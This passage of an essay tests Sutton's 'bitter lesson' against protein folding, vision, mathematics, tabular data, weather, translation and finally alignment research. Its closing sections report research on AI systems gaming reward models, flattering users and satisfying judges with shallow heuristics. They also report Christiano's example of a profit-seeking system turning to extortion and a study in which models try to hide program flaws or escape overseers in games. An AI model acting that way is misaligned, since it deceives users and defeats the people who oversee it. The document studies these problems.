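| Evolutionary alignments | Related species' versions of a protein usually keep the same shape, so parts that touch tend to mutate together | It reads many related sequences side by side and learns which changes go together |
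| Triangle updates | The distance from A to B can't exceed the distance from A to C plus the distance from C to B | It keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and updates each entry from the other two sides of a triangle |
| Invariant point attention | Turning a protein round doesn't change its shape | Its attention gives the same result whichever way the protein faces |

The geometry built into AlphaFold 2 is a different kind of knowledge from what Deep Blue's programmers wrote in. AlphaFold 2 has no formula for scoring hydrogen bonds, for example, but it learned to form them correctly. Jumper and colleagues say the built-in geometry let the network learn far more efficiently from limited data. Earlier programs relied on hand-made scoring systems or simulated physics, so AlphaFold 2's win over them supports Sutton, but it also counts against him because nobody had a plain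 network that could do as well.

In 2024 DeepMind removed some of this structure itself. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, by Abramson, Adler and colleagues, describes a model that also handles DNA, drugs and other molecules, for which amino-acid machinery was a poor fit. The team cut alignment processing from 48 network blocks to four. They also dropped invariant point attention, after finding that removing most of the complexity from the part of AlphaFold 2 that used it made only a modest difference. AlphaFold 3 instead starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step. It learns to handle any orientation by training on randomly rotated examples.

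AlphaFold 3 still predicted single proteins more accurately than its predecessor. But Abramson and colleagues kept the pair table and the 48 blocks that process it almost unchanged, and the model still does worse on proteins with few known relatives. There is much less data for RNA, and on ten RNA molecules the model was less accurate than the best contest entry, which had help from human experts.

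Apple's *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) went much further, using only standard transformer blocks, with no alignments, pair table or triangle updates. The researchers compared models on 70 proteins from CASP14 by TM-score, which measures how well the overall shape matches on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Built-in structure | Mean TM-score |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Alignments, pair table, triangle updates | 0.845 |
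| ESMFold (Meta, 2022) | Pair table and triangle updates, with a protein language model instead of alignments | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | None of these, with the same kind of language model | 0.611 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | None of these, with the same kind of language model | 0.720 |

The plain model, SimpleFold, improved with size and passed ESMFold, but remained well behind AlphaFold 2. From 360 million parameters to 3 billion, each doubling added about 0.015 to its score. At that rate, it would need nearly a trillion parameters to catch up. This estimate is optimistic because the largest model also had over four times as much training data.

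Wang and colleagues trained SimpleFold on about 9 million structures, of which fewer than 2% came from experiments. Nearly all the rest were predictions by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. SimpleFold's design contains less knowledge of proteins than AlphaFold 2's, but most of its training data came from models that had that knowledge built in, which supports Brooks. Testing whether plain networks can do without that knowledge would require training one on experimental structures and raw sequences alone.

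The triangle updates have lasted longest. Six years after CASP14, *TurboPairFormer* (2026) presents a faster way to train them in OpenFold3, an open-source counterpart of AlphaFold 3.

### Vision

The vision transformer was a direct test of Brooks's main example. Researchers at Google cut each picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and fed them to a transformer as if they were words. Apart from the division into patches, the network had almost no built-in information about which parts of a picture are next to each other. During training, it learned a code for each patch's position. Neighbouring patches ended up with similar codes, so the network had learned the layout from the data.

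When trained only on ImageNet, the transformer scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. After pretraining on about 300 million pictures, it scored 88.6% on ImageNet, against 87.5% for Google's best comparable convolutional network. Brooks was right that convolution saves a great deal of learning, since the transformer needed a much larger dataset to overtake, but he was wrong about computation, because the transformer's pretraining took about a quarter as much as the convolutional network's.

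Vision transformers soon needed fewer pictures. In December 2020 researchers at Facebook trained one on ImageNet alone that could compete with convolutional networks. They distorted the pictures heavily during training and got their best results by having the transformer copy a convolutional network's answers, which passed on some of that network's built-in knowledge.

Convolutional networks later caught up with vision transformers on very large datasets. In 2023 a DeepMind team pretrained convolutional networks on about four billion images and found that they matched vision transformers given the same computation. With enough data, convolution seems to have stopped helping without doing any harm, which is good evidence against Sutton's stronger claim that built-in knowledge eventually gets in the way.

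Convolution assumes that neighbouring pixels are related. Walton (2025) explains in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* that this is usually true, but that in a QR code neighbouring pixels are almost unrelated. The assumption still helps on small datasets. Walton and his colleagues put a small convolutional stage in front of a compact transformer and reached 98% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images.

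### Mathematics

In January 2024 DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, while the best earlier program solved 10 and an average gold medallist about 26. One part applied geometry rules written by people to deduce everything it could from a diagram. When this did not produce a proof, a language model suggested a new point or line to add. Without the language model, the program solved 14 problems. The language model was trained on 100 million artificial problems and no human proofs.

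That July, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together earned 28 of 42 points at the Olympiad, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. People had to translate the problems into Lean first. The system took up to three days on some of them, whereas human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

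A year later, a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each earned 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems in English, wrote ordinary proofs and worked within the contestants' time limits. The formal systems had led for only a year, and Google's laboratory had itself moved to the more general method.

Formal checking is still useful, because natural-language proofs need a reader who can spot mistakes. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five of the six 2025 problems, though not all within the time limit. But Lean contains very little knowledge of how to solve a problem. It enforces the rules of logic, much as AlphaGo Zero's simulator enforced the rules of Go. AlphaGeometry's rules were much closer to the built-in knowledge Sutton warned about, and the general models won gold without them.

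### Small tables and small puzzles

For years, the best methods for data in tables, such as medical or bank records, were based on decision trees. A tree asks yes-or-no questions about one column at a time, such as whether a patient is over 60, and the strongest programs combine hundreds of trees. Asking about one column at a time builds in the assumption that each column means something on its own.

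In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux compared tree-based models with neural networks on 45 tables of data, most with about 10,000 rows, and the tree-based models performed better. The researchers then replaced each column with a random mixture of all the columns, which kept the information but destroyed the meaning of each column. The tree-based models lost their lead, which is strong evidence that much of it came from their built-in assumption that each column is meaningful on its own.

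TabPFN, from Frank Hutter's group in Freiburg, outperformed tree-based methods on small tables. It is a transformer, trained on about 100 million artificial tables, that reads a whole table at once and fills in the missing answers, much as GPT-3 picks up a task from examples. In 2025 its designers reported that on tables of up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours.

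TabPFN depends on human knowledge about tables, though its transformer and heavy use of computation make it look like a victory for general methods. People wrote the program that generates its artificial training tables, and they built in the assumption that columns affect one another through chains of cause and effect. The knowledge moved from the learner into the data, as Brooks would have predicted.

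Very small networks also did surprisingly well on Chollet's grid puzzles in 2025. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model had 27 million parameters and a brain-inspired design with one fast part and one slow part. The ARC Prize Foundation examined the model and found that the hierarchy contributed very little. The score came mainly from repeatedly refining the answer and from training on altered copies of the puzzles.

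Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau at Samsung then removed the hierarchy. She reported that her Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, better than the larger hierarchical model. In the foundation's own tests, it scored 40% and 6%. DeepSeek's R1, which is nearly 100,000 times larger, had scored about 16% and 1%.

Much of the built-in knowledge here is in the altered copies of the puzzles. Swapping a puzzle's colours or rotating its grid doesn't change its logic, so the training program made copies with those changes. The Tiny Recursive Model still wasn't the best system on these puzzles when it appeared in October 2025. Grok 4, a general model from xAI, had scored about 67% and 16% that July. The tiny networks can also only solve the kind of puzzle they trained on. But they are good evidence that a small system with the right assumptions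 can beat a far larger one when there are only about a thousand puzzles to learn from.

### Weather and physics

Ordinary weather forecasting programs solve the equations of air movement on a grid. In 2023 DeepMind's GraphCast learned to forecast without these equations by training on 39 years of weather records. It beat the leading European forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

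Google's NeuralGCM (2024) combines the two approaches by solving the equations for large movements of air and using neural networks for things too small for the grid, such as clouds. Its forecasts for one to ten days were about as good as those of purely learned models, so the built-in physics gave it no clear advantage. The physics was more useful over longer periods. Given the sea temperatures, NeuralGCM could track the climate over several decades, with realistic numbers and paths of tropical cyclones. However, it didn't extrapolate to climates very different from today's.

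GraphCast's training data also comes partly from a physics model. Nobody measures the weather everywhere, so meteorologists run a conventional physics simulation, correct it with real observations and save the result. Like SimpleFold, GraphCast learned from the output of a model with built-in knowledge that it lacked itself.

Later learned climate models also included some built-in physics. ACE2, which the Allen Institute for AI described in 2024, has no equations for air movement, but it forces the total mass of dry air and the total moisture to balance. With these constraints, it can run indefinitely without drifting into unrealistic states.

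The case for built-in knowledge is strongest in lattice field theory, where physicists calculate the behaviour of particles such as quarks on a grid of points. The nearly hopeless simulations that Nielsen mentions come from this field. He quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who thinks that learning the symmetries from examples might take exponentially more data and computation than building them in. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind concludes in the same notes that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or "hard to express mathematically".

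### When structure keeps its value

Rezende's rule fits these cases well. People can state the laws of geometry and physics exactly, but not what makes a cat look like a cat. An exactly true constraint also passes the test suggested under Brooks's essay because it never rules out the right answer, whereas convolution only nearly passes and a chess expert's formula fails.

Built-in knowledge can be exactly true without being decisive. AlphaFold 3 dropped built-in rotational symmetry and lost little by doing so. Designers can often teach a network a symmetry by training it on transformed copies of each example, and how hard this is depends on the number of copies.

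| Symmetry | Equivalent versions of one example |
|---|---|
| Turning or mirroring a Go board | 8 |
| Turning a molecule, in steps of about 10 degrees | About 15,000 |
| Turning or mirroring an ARC puzzle and swapping nine colours | 2.9 million |
| Flipping a two-way setting independently at each point of a 10 × 10 grid | About 10³⁰ |

The last row is a simplified form of the symmetry in lattice field theory. No training set could contain even a tiny fraction of the versions of an example that this symmetry produces, so the designer has to build the symmetry in. The other three symmetries are small enough that a network can generalise from a sample of versions. The Tiny Recursive Model, for example, trained on up to about a thousand altered copies of each puzzle.

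Scarce data explains most of the remaining cases. Convolution helped when there were a million pictures, tree-based models when there were thousands of rows of data, and AlphaFold 2's geometry when there were about 100,000 proteins. A scientist with a fixed, small dataset would be foolish to follow Sutton's advice literally. But scarcity can be temporary, because people can label more pictures or generate artificial examples. Several of these methods lost their lead soon after somebody did. Climate is different because nobody can collect records from a warmer future century.

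### Specialising without building in knowledge

A specialised AI system doesn't have to contain much knowledge of its field. This distinction matters because people often cite AlphaFold as proof that specialised AI beats general AI. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, make the distinction in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) while accepting the bitter lesson. They expect designers to need less and less knowledge of proteins, but think a system will still do better if it works only on proteins.

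| | Much built-in knowledge | Little built-in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| One domain | Deep Blue, AlphaFold 2 | AlphaGo Zero, SimpleFold |
| Many domains | Cyc, a store of common-sense rules that people began writing by hand in 1984 | GPT-4 |

The bitter lesson is about the difference between the columns, not the difference between the rows, which is what the dispute over specialisation is about. AlphaGo Zero is as narrow as Deep Blue, but it is one of Sutton's best examples of the bitter lesson.

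Goldfeder and colleagues defend specialisation with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method is best on every possible problem. The argument is weak because the theorem covers every conceivable problem, including pure noise, while the problems people care about have a lot in common. General models have already replaced specialised ones in much of language processing, and they did so at the Olympiad within a year.

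Their better argument is that training on several tasks helps when the tasks share structure and can hurt when they compete for the network's capacity. Internet text contains a lot of mathematical reasoning, so ordinary pretraining gives a language model much of its preparation for the Olympiad. It contains far less about how a particular chain of amino acids folds, and even SimpleFold, the simplest of the protein models, starts from a language model trained only on protein sequences.

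## Why general methods tend to win

General methods overtook methods built on expert knowledge in Go, vision and most of language processing, while lattice field theory still depends on symmetries that physicists build in. Sutton attributes the success of general methods to the falling cost of computation, but that can't be the whole explanation, because cheap computation does little for a learner with nothing to learn from. The supply of data, the complexity of the world and the design of chips may also matter, and some of the pattern may come from people forgetting the general methods that failed. How long the lesson holds depends partly on which of these causes are responsible, since some could run out.

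### Crossing curves

Designers who build in knowledge save a system from having to learn it, but wherever they are wrong, the system stays wrong. In an invented example with n training examples, a specialised system and a general learner have these error rates:

specialised error = 0.10 + 10/n

general error = 1,000/n.

The 0.10 is the share of cases that the designers got wrong, and no amount of data removes it.

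| Training examples | Specialised system | General learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 9,900 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 100,000 | 0.1001 | 0.01 |

A researcher who compared the two at 1,000 examples would see the general learner fail completely and would have no evidence that it would soon overtake the other. The curves cross at n = 990 divided by the floor. If the designers halve the floor to 0.05, the crossing moves to 19,800 examples, so their work keeps them ahead for only one more doubling of the data. If the floor is zero, as with an exact symmetry, the general learner never catches up.

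Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, measured real curves of this kind at Microsoft. They wanted to improve a grammar checker that had to choose between easily confused words such as "then" and "than". Researchers usually trained such programs on a million words or less. Banko and Brill collected a billion, which needed no manual labeling because well-edited text already contains the right word. All four of their learning methods were still improving at a billion words.

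The simplest method looked only at the word before and the word after. Banko and Brill's companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, reports that this method was among the best with a million words of training text and the worst with a billion. The paper also reports that, of the mistakes one of the better methods still made after a billion words, about 57% came from contexts it had seen too rarely, which more text might fix. Another 42% came from sentences that its features, the clues people had chosen for it to use, couldn't settle. More text wouldn't remove those errors, so they are a floor like the one in the invented example.

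None of these programs used hand-written rules, so the experiment doesn't compare human expertise with machine learning. But it does test a clever technique, letting three of the methods vote. Voting was more accurate than any single method on small collections of text, gained little beyond a million words, and reduced accuracy on the largest.

Translation gives a clearer example of a general method overtaking a more specialized one. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a phrase-based system and a neural one on the same English and Spanish text. Both learned from data, but the phrase-based system's designers had assumed that translation works by replacing and reordering phrases. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a human translation.

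| English words in the training text | Phrase-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

When trained on the least text, the neural system wrote fluent Spanish unrelated to the original. It translated a phrase about a Republican strategy to counter Obama's re-election as one about a coordinating body for an announcement of self-determination.

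Two years later, Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, showed that much of this failure came from using settings meant for large datasets. With only 100,000 words of German and English text, a neural system with the old settings scored 0.0, against 15.9 for the phrase-based system. With a smaller vocabulary, smaller batches and more dropout (randomly hiding parts of the input and network during training), it scored 16.6. The 0.7-point lead was not much larger than the variation between training runs, but at 3.2 million words the tuned system led by 32.8 to 26.6.

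So the crossing point depends on how much effort has gone into each method, and published comparisons can make the older one look better than it is. Built-in structure can also make up for poor tuning. Östling and Tiedemann (2017), in *Neural machine translation for low-resource languages*, got acceptable translations from 70,000 tokens by building in information about which words correspond, though they still thought statistical systems were best at that scale. Sennrich and Zhang later added a component that links words directly to their translations, which raised the score of a partly tuned system by 0.6 points but did not improve a fully tuned one.

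### What correct knowledge is worth

The invented example assumes that the experts are partly wrong. Davies and Sankar (2026), in *The value of conceptual knowledge*, consider the case where they are right. In their model, a farmer wants to know how well several fertilisers work and can run a limited number of noisy trials. If he knows that all of them supply nitrogen, he can test a mixture that isolates the nitrogen effect and learn about every fertiliser at once. A farmer without the concept has to spread his trials evenly among the fertilisers.

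Davies and Sankar prove that the advantage of knowing the concept first grows with the number of trials, then shrinks towards zero. The table uses their formulas to illustrate this for ten fertilisers whose effects have a correlation of 0.9, in trials whose noise has ten times the variance of the effects. It shows the error left after the trials as a share of the error before them.

| Trials | Farmer who knows the concept | Farmer who doesn't | Difference, in points |
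|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 99% | 42 |
| 10 | 18% | 91% | 73 |
| 100 | 10% | 50% | 40 |
| 1,000 | 5.3% | 9.1% | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% | under 0.1 |

The concept is more useful when there are few trials, because the farmer who has it can put them all where he will learn the most from them. After thousands of trials, the other farmer has learned the same thing from data.

This supports Sutton's claim that the benefit of built-in knowledge runs out, but not his claim that it gets in the way. The concept is true in this model, so it never does harm. Its advantage also disappears only if the trials can cover every fertiliser. A farmer who can't test some of them needs the concept no matter how many trials he runs, much as climate modellers still need physics. In a related field experiment in Uganda, farmers who received both concepts and data made more profitable decisions than farmers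 who received data alone.

### Cheap computation and expensive experts

Even if the curves are going to cross, someone has to pay to reach the crossing point, and the falling price of computation favours general methods. If a dollar buys 1.39 times as much computation each year, it buys about 20,000 times as much at the end of a thirty-year career as at the start, while an hour of a linguist's time gets no cheaper. A faster chip also helps every learning method in every field, but expert knowledge usually helps in only one, so the cost of improving a general method is spread over far more uses.

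Labelled data can be as expensive as experts, though. Banko and Brill estimated the cost of labelling a billion words by part of speech, assuming people would check the output of a program that was already 95% accurate. At 5.5 seconds a word and $10 an hour, the work would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million. If software could pick out only the errors, the cost would fall to $2 million, and if each correction also fixed nine similar errors, to $200,000. They called this analysis hypothetical, but it shows why general methods did so well on problems where the labels were free.

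Nielsen expected the lesson to lose force gradually as Moore's law slows. He guessed that computation per dollar might still improve by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades, through specialised chips and stacking circuits in three dimensions. If computation per dollar grew by a factor of 1.39 each year, a millionfold improvement would take 42 years.

### Too complex, or too expensive to write down

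Sutton's deeper explanation is that the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write down. Coppola thinks the linguists' logical representations were sound and blames the cost of their time instead. The Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with grammar marked by hand, took years to build and covered syntax but not meaning.

Language models can now write these rules, so it matters whether the obstacle was cost or complexity. If it was cost, models could write millions of rules and symbolic systems might return. If it was complexity, the rules would still miss cases, even if models wrote them cheaply. Coppola wants a language model to propose logical statements and an inference program to check them for consistency, with no person involved. But a set of rules can be consistent and false, so this check could miss a model's confident errors.

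Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, combines the two explanations. He argues that people reason with symbols because they can't process the whole world, and that symbols are convenient because they discard information. For example, a traffic light reduces a busy junction to three colours, but cars that could track every vehicle and pedestrian wouldn't need it. On this account, early AI used symbols because computers were too small for anything richer, and logic couldn't recover the information the symbols left out.

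Sun explains well where the floor comes from, but he offers no experiments. His prediction that richer models will need less explicit reasoning also fits recent history poorly. Models improved greatly after 2024 by writing out more steps, and they now also use Python and formal proof checkers. Learned knowledge seems to have replaced hand-written knowledge much more than it has replaced step-by-step reasoning.

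### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker (2020) offers a less flattering explanation, the "hardware lottery," in which an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. An idea that doesn't suit them can look like a failure for years. Neural networks, for example, need enormous numbers of matrix multiplications, and they took off when researchers ran them on graphics processors, which companies had developed for video games.

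Successful methods then shape the next generation of chips. The blog Computer Architecture Today describes modern processors as very good at large matrix multiplications and calls any idea that needs something else a high-risk long shot. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead the field to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several steps instead of writing it word by word. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can influence hardware too. It advises them to write algorithms for chips that aren't yet widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build those chips.

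The hardware lottery probably explains a good deal about which general method wins, but less about why general methods beat expert knowledge. Statistical systems were already replacing hand-written rules in speech recognition and translation in the 1980s and 1990s, on ordinary processors that run rules well. Hardware can also favour expert knowledge, as when Hsu designed Deep Blue's chips around it. The transformer's win over the LSTM was not only a matter of hardware fit either, since it held when Gundlach and colleagues counted operations instead of time on a chip. However, the transformer's popularity had also brought it years of extra tuning.

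### General methods that failed

People remember the general methods that won, but others failed. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, which looked for steps that would reduce the difference between its current situation and its goal. It solved small puzzles, but larger problems had too many possible steps for it to search. In 1958 R. M. Friedberg of IBM tried to produce programs by making random changes and keeping what worked. Minsky later pointed out that this took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have.

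Edward Feigenbaum and others built expert systems in the following decades partly because general methods had disappointed. In 1980, someone looking back at the history of AI might easily have concluded that knowledge beats general methods.

Sutton's supporters can answer that the early methods lacked computation, and search did come back strongly in chess and Go. This is a fair answer, but they could give it for any general method that failed. If researchers tried twenty general methods in every field and one eventually won, the bitter lesson would hold in every field, but a researcher who picked one of the twenty at random would still choose a losing method nineteen times out of twenty.

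Specialised methods were also filtered by success. Whiteson estimated that researchers threw out 99% of the built-in knowledge they tried, so the surviving general methods competed against the surviving specialised ones. The objection therefore only slightly weakens Sutton's comparison of the winners. It weakens his advice much more, because he can't say in advance which general method to back.

### No free lunch

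The "no free lunch" theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues used to defend specialisation, seems to rule out general methods. David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that all learners do equally well on average across all possible problems. Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each labelled yes or no, and a learner has seen six of the labels. If the four ways of labelling the other two are equally likely, any learner will get one of the two right on average, whatever it learned from the first six. A method that does better than chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others.

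The usual answer is that nearly all possible problems are noise. With 256 inputs, there are 2²⁵⁶ ways to assign binary labels. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ of these, or about one in 10⁴⁷, have a description shorter than 100 bits. The theorem therefore averages almost entirely over noise, in which there is nothing to learn. Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2023 that real data tend to have short descriptions and that neural networks prefer them too. They found that even untrained language models tend to produce simple sequences. Gwern's account of why large networks generalise relies on a similar preference.

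The theorem is therefore not a good argument against general methods, but a learner can't always find a short description even when one exists. The output of a good cipher has a short description, consisting of the program and the key, yet looks like noise to anyone without the key. Nielsen gives the similar example of factoring large numbers. A preference for simplicity is also an inductive bias, so Whiteson is right that learners need one. Researchers still disagree about how domain-specific that bias has to be.

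### When the pattern would stop

| Main cause | General methods should keep winning | They should stop winning |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in built-in knowledge | While data keep growing | Where data run out before the curves cross, or the knowledge is exactly true |
| Prices | While computation gets cheaper faster than expertise | If chips stop getting cheaper, or AI makes expert rules cheap to write |
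| Complexity of the world | Indefinitely | Only in domains simple enough to write down |
| Fit with hardware | While chips favour the same arithmetic | If different chips become common |
| Selection | No prediction | No prediction |

If chip prices stopped falling, general methods would not overtake expert systems in any new fields. A learner that had already overtaken an expert system would stay ahead, because the limit on the expert system's performance would remain.

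Running out of data is the more immediate worry for language models, and an early experiment suggests that machine-made data can't simply make up for the shortage. Banko and Brill trained ten classifiers on a million labelled words, used them to label more text, and kept the examples on which all ten agreed. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% as the text grew to 100 million words, but fell to 95.9% at 500 million. With a billion correctly labelled words it was 98.8%. The classifiers checked their labels against one another, whereas later systems such as Absolute Zero used a Python interpreter to detect their errors.

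More computation can still help when the data are fixed. Sennrich and Zhang beat the phrase-based system without extra text by searching for better settings, which takes another training run for each trial. The BabyLM results also suggest this. If it holds for much larger models, a shortage of text would slow the progress of general methods, but methods built on hand-written knowledge would not regain the lead.

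## What the bitter lesson implies for alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. In chess, speech and vision, general methods won partly because researchers could use a score to see which system was better. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a system does what people intend, so the bitter lesson may not carry over to alignment. Some researchers have tried to apply it by looking for safety methods that improve with more compute. Others think people need to understand these systems before making them larger.

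### Prosaic alignment and the case for theory

Paul Christiano, who later led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, anticipated part of Sutton's essay in November 2016. He put the chance at more than 10% that engineers would reach human-level AI with known methods and more computing power, without learning anything new about how intelligence works. He called such a system prosaic AGI and urged alignment researchers to plan for it. He argued that they could start immediately, since unknown details such as the network's design would matter little to a first workable plan. If the problem had no solution, that would be worth knowing too, because developers would then have to agree to hold back.

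Christiano imagined a company run by a reinforcement-learning system that earns reward for profit. The system might increase profit by selling cheaper widgets, but it might also do so by extorting people or manipulating government policy. Engineers could calculate profit and train a system to increase it, but they had no way to calculate what the shareholders really wanted.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, doubted that anyone could align such a system. MIRI's Nate Soares thinks the world needs a science of artificial minds first. He accepts that the fastest way to build powerful AI probably teaches people little about how it works, and considers this the problem. Without a theory, regulators can't tell a real solution from a fake one. A method could pass every laboratory test, then fail the first time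 a system had a real chance to seize power. He compares this to Newton's physics, which made excellent predictions but would misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks MIRI wants a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, while he only wants to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when building them.

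Christiano's guess about the technology has held up well. The strongest systems of 2026 are large neural networks that learn by prediction and reinforcement, and nobody can explain most of what happens inside them. The theory-first programme hasn't produced a method that laboratories use, and in January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of its technical research. But Soares's point about the first real test doesn't depend on MIRI's record, and more laboratory testing can't fully resolve it.

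### Learned values and written ones

Hand-written rules for good behaviour, like those for grammar, cannot cover every case. Laboratories therefore let models learn what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

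In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when a system optimises that prediction too hard. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they picked the best of many answers according to a small one, the large model's reward followed

d × (α − β × d),

where d measures how far the chosen answers had moved from the language model's usual ones, and α and β are fitted constants. The formula peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone, even though the small model's score keeps rising. Larger imitations pushed the peak further out. So compute helps when it goes into a better judge, but eventually hurts when it goes into pleasing a fixed one.

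Anthropic's constitutional AI, also from 2022, replaces many of the human comparisons with a written list of principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a principle, and is then trained on the rewritten versions. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices train the reward model.

Although designers write a constitution by hand, most of it states what people want, whereas Sutton warned against building in knowledge of how to achieve a goal. AlphaGo Zero's designers likewise had to supply the rule that determines who wins a game of Go. A principle such as "be honest" should also become more useful as models improve, because a better model can interpret it more accurately, while a list of banned words remains just as crude. Anthropic moved in this direction with its January 2026 constitution, in which it mostly explains its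 reasons and keeps only a short list of absolute prohibitions.

Any constitution still contains some knowledge in Sutton's sense, such as advice on how to weigh one consideration against another, and a wiser system might find that advice mistaken. *The Sweet Lesson*, an essay that applies Sutton's argument to AI safety, raises the more practical question of whether a model trained this way internalises its constitution or learns shallow heuristics that satisfy the judge. The reward model's score can't settle this, because both would earn the same reward.

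### Safety scores that track ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything that scaling doesn't already improve. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. Using principal component analysis, they found the weighted combination of these tests on which the models differed most, and used it to give each model a capability score. This combination captured about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tended to behave worse.

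| Benchmark | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |

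The tests of general ability correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average, so the first three benchmarks are hard to distinguish from additional tests of general ability. Their correlations with training compute were about as high. A company could train a larger model, get higher scores on these benchmarks and announce progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

The results fit a distinction between knowing what is ethical and acting on it. Larger models know more about ethics, but the larger chat models in this sample were also more inclined to flatter. The study doesn't establish why. More capable models also tend to come from richer companies that give them more training on human preferences, and people like agreement, so the flattery may come from that training rather than from size. But Ren and colleagues found nearly the same correlation, −65.6%, among models without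 the chat training, which is evidence against that explanation.

The bitter lesson therefore applies to some safety problems but not others. If scale alone makes models better at avoiding misconceptions, safety researchers can leave that problem to the companies scaling up models. Sycophancy needs separate work. Ren and colleagues want new benchmarks to report their correlation with capability so that researchers can tell which kind of problem a benchmark measures. However, a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a meaningless test would have one too.

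### Oversight that improves with compute

*The Sweet Lesson* argues that solutions to AI safety should get better as compute grows. One of its examples is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge. If longer debates expose more errors, then more compute makes the method more reliable. The essay also argues that theorists should work out whether a method would be safe with unlimited compute, and that experimenters should check whether real systems meet the theorists' assumptions.

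Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the hardest case, in which people must supervise a system more capable than they are. No such system existed across the board, so the OpenAI team put a small model in the supervisor's place. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison they also trained the large model on correct answers. Their measure was

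performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor),

where the student is the large model trained on weak labels and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct ones. If the supervisor gets 60% right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model of about GPT-2's ability typically recovered about half the performance gap between that model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. A student that only imitated its supervisor would have recovered none of it. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for trusting its own confident answers when they contradicted the labels raised the figure to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, the recovered share shrank as the student grew. Training a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one, helped on chess but had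 little or no effect elsewhere.

The worst results came from the task closest to real alignment work, predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer. Large models trained on a smaller model's labels recovered only about 10% of the gap between the smaller model's performance and what the large models achieved with correct labels. Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without new techniques. They also warned that their setup may be easier than supervising a superhuman model, because the large model had read plenty of human writing at the level the test required, and no text shows superhuman performance.

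In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated how the chance of catching a misbehaving system changes with the gap in ability between it and its overseer. They had models play four games in which a Guard tries to keep control and a Houdini tries to escape it. In one game the Houdini hides a flaw in a program, and in another it plays an AI trying to break out of a fictional company. They gave every model an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role, and fitted lines relating these ratings to the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers.

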